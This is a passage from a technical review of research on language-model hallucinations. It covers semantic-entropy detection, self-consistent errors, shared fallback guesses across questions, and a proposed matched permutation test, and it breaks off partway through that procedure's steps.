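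In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues measured the pattern with an encoder. They wrote 100 questions about yearly events, such as who won the Boston Marathon, and asked each one about both 2020 and 2022. Ten base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters each answered all 200 questions 150 times, for a total of 300,000 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the answers, and its labels matched human labels for 88% of a sample of 1,000. Fewer than 1% of the answers were some form of "I don't know".

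The researchers encoded the answers with a version of Sentence-BERT and measured the distances between answers that one model gave to one question. Correct answers were generally closer to each other than hallucinated answers were. To check that this wasn't chance, they measured the gap between the two sets of distances using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which the values in one distribution would have to shift to turn it into the other. They then shuffled the labels 100 times and repeated the comparison. For most questions, the gap with the real labels was well above the gaps with shuffled labels.

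Shuffling is a good test here because it moves labels between whole answers instead of treating the 11,175 pairs of answers to a question as independent. But the Wasserstein distance has no sign, so the test only shows that the two categories differ in spread. The distances between answers show that the hallucinated answers are usually more spread out.

The categories also overlap a lot. On average, a correct answer and a hallucinated one were only 1.13 times as far apart as two answers from the same category. This ratio measures how separate the categories are, so it can't show whether hallucinated answers vary more than correct ones. For example, if the average distance between the categories were 0.79, the ratio would be 1.13 whether the average distances within them were 0.6 for correct answers and 0.8 for hallucinated ones, or 0.7 for both.

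Ricco and colleagues then used the labels to find the direction that best separates the two categories for each question. The ratio rose to 7.26 along that direction, but this is much weaker evidence of separation than it seems. Each vector has 384 entries and each question has at most 150 answers, so some direction will nearly always separate the categories, even if the labels are random. The method includes a correction that limits this problem, but the 7.26 appears to have been calculated on the same answers used to find the direction.

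A fairer test is to find the direction using two thirds of the answers and classify the rest. This gave an average accuracy of 87.2%. Calling every answer hallucinated would have scored about 81%, because that share of the answers was hallucinated. For Mistral-7B, that rule would have been slightly more accurate than the method (87.6% against 86.8%). The method also needs 30 to 50 labelled answers to the same question, and labelling them requires already knowing the correct answer.

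The choice of questions also limits the finding. Ricco and colleagues kept a question for a given model only if the model gave at least five correct and five hallucinated answers, which removed 22% of the question-model pairs. They wanted to study cases where the model had the knowledge but sometimes failed to produce it. But the rule excludes every question that a model always got wrong, where it might repeat the same error.

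Mixed results like these may be unusual. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three base models trivia questions and real search queries, and took six short answers to each. On about 95% of the questions, the models got all six right or all six wrong. The researchers sampled at a lower temperature and took far fewer answers, so they were less likely to see a mixture, but the gap between the two studies is large.

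Some of the scatter may not come from invented facts. In Ricco and colleagues' study, Claude was instructed to count an answer as hallucinated if it contradicted itself or failed to address the question, which can happen when a base model drifts off topic. The study also asked for extensive, detailed answers, so an answer could name the right winner but invent the finishing time. That answer would count as hallucinated even though its main claim agrees with the correct answers.

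### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this pattern in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method aims to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another random draw could produce a different one. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named KRAS G12C and sometimes named KRAS G12D instead.

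1. Sample ten answers to the question from one model, at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Compare each answer with the first member of every existing group. If each implies the other in the context of the question, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Work out each group's share, *p*ₖ. The full version adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the group. A simpler version just counts the answers, and it works about as well.
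4. Calculate the entropy of the shares.

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

When the clusters' shares come from counts, the entropy is the logarithm of the effective number of clusters. If ten answers split into two clusters of five, each cluster has a share of 0.5 and contributes 0.5 × 0.69, so the total is 0.69.

| How the ten answers split | Semantic entropy | Effective number of groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
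| All ten agree | 0 | 1 |
| Nine and one | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| Five and five | 0.69 | 2 |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 | 10 |

The detector scores the question as a whole, so if five answers are right and the other five share an error, all ten get the same score. Ten answers are also a small sample. A model that departs from its usual answer 10% of the time will show no disagreement in about 35% of such samples (0.9¹⁰), so a score of 0 doesn't mean the model always gives the same answer.

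Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five question sets and six models, including versions of Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters. They sampled a separate answer to each question at low temperature and measured how well semantic entropy predicted whether that answer was wrong. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

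In one of their examples, the detector correctly flagged a question about what the protein STARD10 does, because Llama 2 gave a different function each time. It wrongly flagged a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the date as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998. The detector groups answers together only if each implies the other, and the year alone doesn't imply the full date, so these answers fell into separate groups even though none of them was wrong.

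Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of one person can differ by mentioning different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, then compared the claim with three new answers to each question. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

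Semantic entropy works better on some models than others. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Semantic entropy, calculated from five answers per question, tended to be higher for correct answers than for hallucinated ones. A simpler check of how many claims the answers shared had an AUC of 0.638, and asking the model to evaluate itself reached 0.688. The study pooled three subject areas whose hallucination rates differed by a factor of 37, so a score that was higher in the area with few hallucinations would be higher for correct answers overall, even if it detected hallucinations within each area.

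Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from training data. The method still did fairly well on benchmarks that included such errors, so most of the tested models' mistakes were probably arbitrary. That may not hold for other models or questions.

### Ten answers, one group

Training a base model to be an assistant may reduce the disagreement between answers that semantic entropy depends on. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to draw out common misconceptions. Each version answered every question ten times.

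| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of groups in ten answers | 9.26 | 3.58 |
| Questions with a single group | 1.0% | 28.5% |

The instruction-tuned version's answers fell into a single group for 40% of all 790 questions that Liu used. Semantic entropy is 0 for each of those questions, so it can't rank them, and its AUC among them is necessarily 0.500. In a smaller test with five answers per question, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 reduced the share of questions with a single group from 62% to 38%, but didn't solve the problem.

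These figures depend heavily on how Liu grouped the answers. The main method groups two answers together if they share at least 40% of their distinct character bigrams (pairs of adjacent characters), and it also merges answers that are linked through a third. "He was born in 1946" and "He was born in 1964" share 15 of 19 bigrams, or 79%, so they would count as the same answer. Two correct answers that are worded differently could count as different. The base model's 9.26 groups may therefore reflect varied wording as much as varied meaning.

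Other ways of grouping give very different results. When Liu applied two-way entailment to the instruction-tuned model's answers, the answers to only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions formed a single group. Liu argues that the entailment models wrongly separated paraphrases, which is plausible for answers that add different details. Grouping by embeddings at a cosine threshold of 0.85 instead raised the figure to 79% of the full set.

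The embedding figures are also sensitive to the choice of threshold and encoder. For another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of questions with a single group fell from 94% to 14% when the threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.90. With a second encoder, it fell from 98% to 52%. At 0.85, the two encoders' group counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated (0.033). Liu takes this as a sign that they independently confirm the collapse, but it is at least as likely to mean that they disagree about which questions collapsed. The correlation is hard to interpret, however, when nearly every question has one group.

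The number of groups also depends on how long the answers are. The main tests cut answers off at 40 tokens. In a test on 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group from 32% to 8%, and raised the average number of groups from 3.0 to 8.3. The gap between 9.26 and 3.58 therefore depends partly on the limit. The longer answers may not differ more in substance, since they also have more room to differ in wording.

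Instruction-tuned models also differ from one another. The bigram method put all of Llama-3.2-3B's answers in a single group on 5.5% of the 200 questions. For Mistral-7B the figure was 1.0%, the same as for Qwen's base version. The direction of Liu's main result is believable, particularly for Qwen, but the size of the effect remains uncertain when answers are compared by meaning.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) gives another reason to measure variety in answers separately from variety in wording. It compares base and instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, where each model also writes a rationale. Instruction tuning generally made the choices less varied, but the wording of the rationales became more varied in some models and less varied in others. It also didn't consistently make the models' confidence a better guide to accuracy.

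### Did the loss of variety break the detector?

Liu attributes semantic entropy's poor performance on TruthfulQA to the collapse, which can only be part of the explanation. On questions where the bigram method found more than one group, semantic entropy still had an AUC of just 0.572. With entailment grouping, the AUC was about 0.51 even though over 90% of the questions had more than one group, so ties between single-group questions can't account for the low score.

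The questions may be a bigger problem, because a model that has learned a popular misconception can give wrong answers that agree in substance but differ in detail, and correct answers to a contested question can vary just as much. Liu's labels also add noise, because they came from a 3-billion-parameter model whose agreement with TruthfulQA's reference answers was only moderate (kappa of 0.487).

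Token entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about each next token averaged over one answer, gave some signal on questions where repeated sampling gave none. When all the sampled answers to a question fell into a single group, token entropy had an AUC of 0.603. It can still be informative in these cases because a model can be uncertain about the wording and give the same answer each time. But an AUC of 0.603 is weak, and in half of the benchmark's 24 categories token entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

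It was better at detecting errors in school maths problems, with an AUC of 0.724, but answer length was better still, at 0.849. On TruthfulQA, asking the model whether its own answer was true did worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.427, because the model labelled nearly 90% of its answers "True".

### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied repeated errors. They took the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely token, then sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong, they called the error self-consistent when all 16 answers meant the same thing and inconsistent when any differed. This definition of self-consistency is strict, though the low temperature makes it easier to meet.

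In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Detectors based on disagreement would therefore catch a smaller share of the larger models' errors. Suppose a small model makes 200 errors and a larger one makes 80, and 40 of each model's errors are self-consistent. A detector that caught every inconsistent error would miss 20% of the small model's errors and half of the larger one's.

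Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on four models and two question sets. The ranges below cover all eight combinations.

| Detector | AUC on inconsistent errors | AUC on self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
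| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The poor result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition. If every error in the test has an entropy of 0, no error can have a higher entropy than a correct answer. The detector can at best tie, and a tie counts as half a success, so its AUC is half the share of correct answers that also have an entropy of 0. The lowest score of 0.36 therefore means that about 73% of the correct answers were perfectly consistent. A few scores are above 0.5, which is possible because the detector used its own ten samples, in which some errors could have an entropy above 0.

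The probe results are more informative, since the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't guarantee that probes will fail. A probe can distinguish many repeated errors from correct answers, so a model's activations contain some information about the error that isn't in its answers. However, the probes learned from labelled examples, and their AUC on self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when Tan and colleagues trained them on one question set and tested them on the other.

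A model can also repeat an error even when it is able to give the right answer. Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and added ordinary instructions or changes of tone to the prompt. Between 4% and 14% of the answers then became wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the type of prompt. For example, Mistral-7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when the prompt also asked for replies "entirely grounded in facts and precision".

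Simhi and colleagues measured how many of these errors were made with high certainty, using semantic entropy and two measures based on first-token probabilities. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones, which should keep the number of certain errors low. Even so, between 9% and 43% of the errors counted as certain. By semantic entropy alone, 11% of Mistral-7B's errors on the trivia questions and 20% on the search queries were certain. For its instruction-tuned version, the figures were 23% and 31%.

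Simhi and colleagues compared the sets of certain errors that a model made under different prompts, dividing the number of questions in both sets by the number in either. On the search queries, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, the overlap was 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for random sets of the same size drawn from the model's errors. The overlap is well above chance, so these certain errors were not just random leftovers from an imperfect threshold. Still, most of the certain errors under one prompt didn't recur as certain errors under another.

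*DECK* (2026) distinguishes repetition from token probability. A model may repeat a wrong answer while giving some of its tokens low probability, so token probabilities can reveal an error that repeated sampling misses. Neither method detects a wrong answer that is both repeated and highly probable. A second model acting as a judge can catch it if it has the relevant information. If no model could have the information needed to answer the question, a confidently fabricated answer can pass all three checks.

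Researchers use the word "confabulation" in nearly opposite senses. Farquhar and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily from one sample to the next. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for a question that the model gets wrong in every wording and under all plausible settings. If the model is wrong on the original wording but right on at least one equivalent wording, the same paper calls the error a "semantic illusion".

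### What agreement is evidence for

Agreement between repeated answers shows that the model strongly favours one answer to that prompt. Whether that answer is likely to be true also depends on how often the model is right on such questions and how often it repeats itself when it is wrong.

Suppose a model gives the same correct answer ten times out of ten on 90% of the questions it can answer, and the same wrong answer every time on 25% of those it can't. If it can answer 80% of the questions, then 72% of all questions get a repeated correct answer and 5% get a repeated wrong one, so a repeated answer is correct about 94% of the time. On harder questions, of which the model can answer only 30%, the figure drops to 61%. If those questions also involve popular misconceptions, and the model repeats the same wrong answer on 60% of the ones it can't answer, the figure drops to 39%, although the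 user sees ten matching answers in every case.

Disagreement is informative for similar reasons. In the first case, the model can answer only about 35% of the questions with some disagreement correctly, so those answers are worth checking. But some disagreement is harmless, as with the BSkyB dates, and the most common answer can still be right when most of the answers are wrong. For example, if three out of ten answers are correct and the other seven are each wrong in a different way, the correct answer is still the most common.

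Sampling the same model more often gives a more precise estimate of its preferences, but it can't show whether those preferences match the facts. Rewording the question is a slightly better test, and asking another model is better still, because models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and comes from another developer, so two similar models might share more errors. But Simhi and colleagues also found little overlap between models of similar size from different developers. Among questions that both models could answer, the sets they got wrong after a change of prompt overlapped by only 9% to 16%.

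## Why hallucinated answers to different questions can resemble each other

A model's repeated hallucinations about one question usually differ from one another, but its hallucinations about different questions may still have something in common. The claim is that hallucinated answers to different questions can be more similar to each other than answers to different questions paired at random, regardless of category. A stronger version says that hallucinated answers also resemble each other more than correct answers do.

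Nobody appears to have published a test of either version of the claim with SimCSE. The claim is based on a plausible mechanism, experiments on how models guess, and several cases in which a model produced the same fabricated output for different inputs.

A correct answer contains information specific to its question. For example, 1946 is the right birth year for one person but the wrong one for most others. When a model lacks the information, it gives a fallback answer, which contains less that is specific to the question. The rest comes from sources that stay the same across questions, such as the model's habits or its training examples.

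### A shared part and a question-specific part

A small calculation shows what this does to the cosines. Suppose the vector of every answer in a category has the form

**e**ᵣ = √*f* **u** + √(1 − *f*) **v**ᵣ

Here **u** is the same for every answer in the category, **v**ᵣ is specific to question *r*, and *f* is the shared fraction. All the **u** and **v** vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. When we multiply out the cosine between answers to two different questions, only the shared part is left:

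**e**ᵣ · **e**ₛ = *f*

If the shared fraction is 0.1 for correct answers and 0.3 for hallucinated ones, then 0.1 and 0.3 are also the two within-category similarities.

The average similarity of random pairs depends on the share of answers that are hallucinated. If both categories have the same **u**, a correct answer and a hallucinated one have a cosine of √0.1 × √0.3, or 0.17. When half the answers are hallucinated, random pairs average 0.19, so hallucinated answers (0.3) are well above that average and correct ones (0.1) are below it. When 90% are hallucinated, random pairs average 0.28, and most of the hallucinated answers' excess over the average disappears, although the answers haven't changed. Studies should therefore report the similarity of correct answers too.

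The weaker version of the claim can also hold without the stronger one. Suppose both categories have a shared fraction of 0.1, but their **u** vectors are perpendicular because correct answers share one manner and hallucinated answers share another. In an even mix of the two, the average similarity between unrelated answers is 0.05, while the average within each category is 0.1.

We can include repeated answers to one question by adding a third part that is new in every draw. Same-question similarity is then the shared fraction plus the question's fraction, while cross-question similarity is still the shared fraction.

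| | Shared by all answers | Specific to the question | New in each draw | Same-question similarity | Cross-question similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hallucinated | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In this example, hallucinated answers vary more when the same question is repeated and resemble each other more across different questions. The imaginary model that picked every unknown birthday from the same five dates is an extreme case, because its guesses don't depend at all on whose birthday is asked about.

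### A guess that ignores the question

Fine-tuning can teach a model to guess in this way, as Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, showed. Some fine-tuning examples are unfamiliar, which means that they ask about things the model didn't learn in pretraining. It is hard for the model to learn the link between such a question and its answer. It can still reduce its training loss by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions tend to be. The best guess of this kind, which Kang and colleagues call an intelligent "blind guess", is

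*G* = arg minₚ Σᵢ *L*(*P*, *s*ᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples *i*

*P* is a distribution over answers, *s*ᵢ is the target answer or reward for example *i*, and *L* is the loss. The questions don't appear in the formula, so *G* is the same for all of them. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, *G* is the distribution of the target answers. If half the unfamiliar examples have the answer B and half have C, guessing B and C with equal probability gives an average loss of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), compared with 1.39 for guessing A to D with equal probability.

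Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two versions of a training set from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In the first, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the second, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

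At that limit, the second model reproduces both patterns with letters instead of sentences. Its guesses on two different questions agree half the time, while evenly spread correct letters would agree a quarter of the time. Its repeated guesses on one question agree only half the time, but a well-known answer would come up nearly every time.

The researchers repeated the test with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, and three training sets. The model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" as the target for every unfamiliar example, gave that response more often instead. A third model was trained with just as many "I don't know" targets, but on examples chosen without regard to familiarity, and it declined to answer familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often. The second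 model's behavior therefore depended on which examples had the "I don't know" target, and the number of those targets can't explain it.

Reinforcement learning gave similar results. A correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3, so guessing at random among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. When declining also scored −3, the model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions, and when declining scored 0, it learned to decline. If declining scores 0, guessing is better on average only when the guess has more than a 60% chance of being right.

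These experiments are good evidence that answers can drift towards a question-independent guess, at least in a small model from 2023. But such a guess doesn't necessarily make answers more alike. If the unfamiliar examples have their true answers as targets, as in the first TriviaQA model, *G* amounts to drawing one of those true answers at random. Two such draws are on average about as similar as two correct answers to different questions of the same kind, because both pairs come from the same pool. Hallucinated answers will be more alike than correct ones only if the guesses are more concentrated than the distribution of true answers.

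Training data can concentrate guesses, as the examples with only B and C did, and so can low-temperature sampling. Suppose *G* gives the most common surname a probability of 2% and every other surname less. At temperature 1, two guesses rarely match. As the temperature approaches 0, the model outputs the most common surname for every person whose surname it hasn't learned. When the model has learned the answers, lowering the temperature makes repeated answers to the same question agree, but answers to different questions still differ.

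### From repeating to inventing

A model's fallback behaviour also depends on how capable the model is. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) prompted models to list more facts than they knew or than existed. One prompt started a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. Another started a list of 25 manga drawn by Haru Tanemura, an artist the researchers invented.

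Weaker models mostly repeated items they had already listed. As models got stronger, they shifted to what the researchers call degenerate text, such as one sentence pattern repeated with a different name each time, and then to new false items. This order was the same whether the stronger model had more parameters, longer pretraining or instruction tuning. On the made-up subjects, the share of hallucinated items rose from about 15% in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Within a single long output, models shifted in the opposite direction, from correct items to invented ones and then to repetition.

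This repetition happens within one answer, so it isn't evidence that answers to different questions are alike. A long list of manga that repeats its third title and a list of colours that repeats "blue" may share little besides their layout. The ordering does suggest that how similar answers are across questions could depend on the model. If stronger models fall back on more elaborate inventions, their fallback answers may vary more, but Ivgi and colleagues did not compare answers across questions.

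### The same invention for different inputs

The clearest examples of models repeating the same hallucinations across different inputs come from speech recognition. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's transcription model Whisper 301,317 clips that contained no speech, such as animal noises and static. Whisper produced text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up about 25% of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10%, and the ten most common outputs accounted for over half. Other frequent outputs were subtitle credits, which suggests that the repeated phrases came from video captions in the training data.

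The clips contained no words to transcribe, so the output came mostly from the model's defaults. Given the shares of the most common phrases, about 7.5% of all pairs of invented transcripts must be identical, whereas real transcripts of different recordings would almost never match.

Whisper's hallucinations also varied for the same sound. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 clips to fixed lengths, only 18% to 31% of the hallucinated transcripts matched the text for the original clip. Between 47% and 85% of the hallucinated transcripts came from the 30 most common hallucinations. Changing the length isn't the same as sampling again, because it changes the input. Still, the results show that a model can hallucinate different text for the same sound while reusing common hallucinations across different sounds.

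The pattern also appears on recordings of people talking. *HALAS* (2026) collects human-annotated errors from several speech models. On average, each model's ten most common phrases accounted for 55% of its hallucinations, and the top thirty accounted for 75%. Different models produced similar sets of phrases, but the comparison excluded phrases that occurred only once, and excluding them would make the models look more alike. Many of the common phrases are a single word, such as "okay". A chatbot's answer is much longer, so exact repeats should be rarer.

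Models that answer questions can have default answers too. *Hyperphantasia* (2025) tested models that accept images, using several types of visual puzzle, one of which has a short number as its answer. On that type, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "2023" to 60 of 100 medium-difficulty puzzles, so at least 36% of the pairs of answers to different puzzles were identical. LLaVA-OneVision 7B answered "123" to half of the easy ones. The defaults differed between models and weren't always so common. On the hard puzzles, Claude gave its most common answer only ten times in 100.

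Longer texts can also share invented details. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) gave each model 30 prompts asking for biographies of fictional experts in various professional settings, at temperature 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the expert Aris Thorne 93% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez 66% of the time. At these rates, about 87% of pairs of Gemini's biographies and 44% of pairs of Claude's would share that name. Later Claude models used Elena Vasquez in only 6% to 30% of biographies.

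These prompts asked for fiction, so the names aren't hallucinations, but people have since presented some of them as real. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records in the research repository Zenodo attributed to two non-existent journals. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. The records may come from one automated operation, so they are weak evidence of how often models invent this name when asked for a fact.

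Such defaults can be much more concentrated than the training data. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) studied stories that models wrote with little direction, in which a lighthouse keeper called Elias keeps appearing. In the post-training data of the open model OLMo 3, only about 3,050 of the 78,958 stories (just under 4%) contained any of 11 unusual words typical of these model-written stories, yet those 3,050 had a disproportionately large influence on what the model wrote. If the same thing happens when a model lacks a fact, its guesses would be more concentrated than the true answers, as the stronger version of the claim requires. This remains an open question, because a story prompt permits almost any name, while a factual question narrows the choice to plausible ones.

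Fallback answers can be specific. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026), models completed statements about people, places and other subjects, including some they didn't know. A general completion would have been safer, just as "in Europe" is safer than "in Lyon". But the models overwhelmingly gave specific completions, even though their internal activations carried a signal about whether they knew the entity. This counts against the idea that hallucinated answers resemble each other because they are all noncommittal. However, a specific detail can still be unrelated to the question, as when Gemini used the name "Aris Thorne" for nearly everyone.

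Invented details can also follow a pattern without being identical. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) found four recurring patterns among the non-existent code packages that models used in 2,794 programming tasks. A count of exact repeats would miss this kind of similarity.

### Predictable inventions

*Shared Imagination* tested language models on 8,840 questions about invented concepts in 17 subjects. When the question-writing model wrote a question directly, the answering models chose the answer it had marked as correct 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The rate rose to 86% when the question-writing model first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about the concept and based the question on it, even though the answering models never saw the paragraph.

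Option length explains some of this. For most of the question-writing models, the marked answer was the longest option in over half of the questions based on a paragraph. On those same questions, choosing the option to which an open model gave the highest probability per token matched the marked answer only about half the time, less often than the models' own answers did. Three AI researchers who tried 340 of the questions also scored much lower than the models. The percentages exclude questions that a model declined to answer, which for some models were a large share of the directly written ones.

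Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well before instruction tuning as after it, while models from before ChatGPT, including one with 20 billion parameters, were close to chance. The researchers suspect that the agreement comes from pretraining data. That is plausible but hard for outsiders to check, because most developers don't publish their data.

The study supports one part of the mechanism, that invented content can be predictable. In one example, Llama 3 8B made up a property of quarks and asked how it relates to energy density. The marked answer was that the two are directly proportional. That relation would suit almost any pair of invented quantities, so a model that relies on it could give similar answers to many questions.

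*Shared Imagination* compares answers to the same question and didn't test whether answers to different questions were alike. Its cosine similarities, from 0.44 to 0.63 with text-embedding-3-large, are between questions that different models wrote on the same subject, including their answer options. Real exam questions on one subject would also resemble each other, but the study gives no figure for those. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 says the models answer with remarkable "consistency", which is a better word than the earlier abstract's "success" because the questions have no true answers.

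### Evidence that seems to point the other way

*Hallucination Detection* (Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers asked two models 64 questions about the period from September 2022 to September 2023, such as how cryptocurrencies had performed. Llama 2's training data ended in September 2022, so they treated all its answers as hallucinated. A Llama 3 model had training data up to December 2023, so they treated all its answers as correct. Each model gave 16 answers per question, for a total of 1,024 answers, which form 523,776 pairs. Only 7,680 of those pairs (1.5%) join answers to the same question, so almost all the comparisons are between answers to different questions.

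The distances in the two groups differed, with the upper quarter more spread out for hallucinated answers. A larger distance means less similarity, so if anything this result goes against the claim.

The evidence is weak, though, because every hallucinated answer came from Llama 2 and every correct one from Llama 3, so a difference in how the two models write would look the same as a difference between hallucinated and correct answers. The labels are also assumptions, and some questions, such as whether there were significant data breaches, are broad enough to answer correctly without any knowledge of the period. The reported statistical significance adds little, because the half a million pairs overlap and so are not independent observations.

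The method would also discard most of the stock hedges and sentence patterns that fallback answers might share, because Ricco and colleagues removed common words, extracted up to ten keywords from each answer, and encoded those with BERT. But nearly every question contained the phrase "between September 2022 and September 2023", so answers that repeated it could have ended up with the same keywords whether or not they were correct.

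Zavhorodnii, Dehtiarov and Konovalenko (2025), in *A novel hallucination classification framework*, used the same model, Llama 3.1, to write both correct and fabricated answers to 500 questions. They encoded the answers and reduced each vector to three numbers. The centre of the fabricated answers was 5.9 from the centre of the reference answers, about twice the distance for the correct answers (2.9). This is consistent with the two categories having different **u** vectors. But the prompt told the model to fabricate these answers, and that shared instruction could easily have made them similar in style. The distances between centres also don't show how alike the answers within each category are.

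Ali (2026) raises a different kind of challenge in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, which tests whether a model tends to get groups of questions right or wrong together. The model answers all the questions in each of 30 to 100 passes, and each answer is scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Ali calculates the correlation between each pair of questions across the passes. If the questions are independent, the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix should stay below roughly (1 + √γ)², where γ is the number of questions divided by the number of passes. For Llama 3 8B, with 173 questions and 100 passes, that limit is 5.36.

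No eigenvalue exceeded the limit in any of the 12 runs with a separate random seed for every answer. Between two and four exceeded it in the three runs where all the questions in a pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples. The test would have missed a small group of related questions, but it could detect weak structure spread over many questions if the results varied for enough of them.

Ali's result doesn't contradict the claim, because answers can be statistically independent and still alike. In the five-dates example, the model draws a date for each person separately, so getting one person right makes it no more likely to get another right. Its answers about two people still agree one time in five. Ali's test would not detect this similarity, because it measures whether results vary together from pass to pass and doesn't compare the content of the answers.

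The study contains an example of a question-independent guess. In the original order of the options, Llama-3.2-1B chose A in 81% of its replies, and according to a model fitted to its answers, 90% of Llama's guesses were A. At that rate, two guesses on different questions would have the same letter at least 81% of the time. When Ali moved the options to different letters, Llama still preferred A. These guesses are similar in text but not in meaning, because A stands for something different in each question.

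Ali's main finding matters when measuring similarity across questions. If several answers share a seed, the same random numbers can push them towards the same choice at the same step, so each answer should have its own seed. Worked examples in the prompt can also make answers more alike. Llama 3 8B copied the answer letters from its examples, and a model may copy more when it doesn't know the answer. That would make hallucinated answers alike for a reason that disappears when the examples are removed.

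### What else could make a category look alike

Hallucinated and correct answers can differ in several ways unrelated to hallucination, so a comparison between categories needs closely matched answers. The same-prompt comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* needs them too.

The most obvious reason hallucinated answers resemble each other is that the questions share a topic, as in the HotpotQA example. The questions can also be of the same type. If a model mostly gets dates wrong and places right, many of its hallucinated answers will be dates.

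Hallucinated answers can also differ in length from other answers, sometimes because of the labelling rule. Under the faithfulness criterion, longer answers are more likely to count as hallucinated because they contain more details that go beyond the reference. They also have more room for the general remarks and polite phrases that chatbots use regardless of the question, which could raise their cosine similarity to one another.

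Stock hedges are harder to classify. A model that is unsure may write "While exact records are limited" before inventing a date. The hedge is part of the effect in a study of whether fallback answers are alike, but it confounds a study of whether models reuse inventions. The simplest solution is to measure the answers with and without their hedges. In either case, answers that only decline should be in their own category, because a few dozen near-identical refusals could raise the average similarity a great deal.

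The average must include only pairs of answers to different questions. In the table above, hallucinated answers have a similarity of 0.6 within the same question and 0.3 across questions. If 10% of the pairs joined answers to the same question, the average would rise from 0.3 to 0.33 for hallucinated answers and from 0.1 to 0.18 for correct ones. This would shrink the measured difference between the two groups from 0.2 to 0.15.

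### A matched permutation test

The best way to control for topic is to compare a correct and a hallucinated answer to the same question. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of how people respond to refusals, matched its answers this way, although a model wrote the hallucinated ones on request. Answers that a model got wrong on its own are better for measuring similarity.

1. Sample many answers to each question from one model, with the same prompt format and a separate seed for each answer, and label them.
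2. Keep the questions that have at least one correct and one hallucinated answer of similar length, for example within 20% of each other. Choose one such pair at random for each question.
3. Calculate the average cosine between the hallucinated answers. Every pair now joins two different questions.
4. For each question, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two labels, and calculate the average again. Do this 9,999 times.
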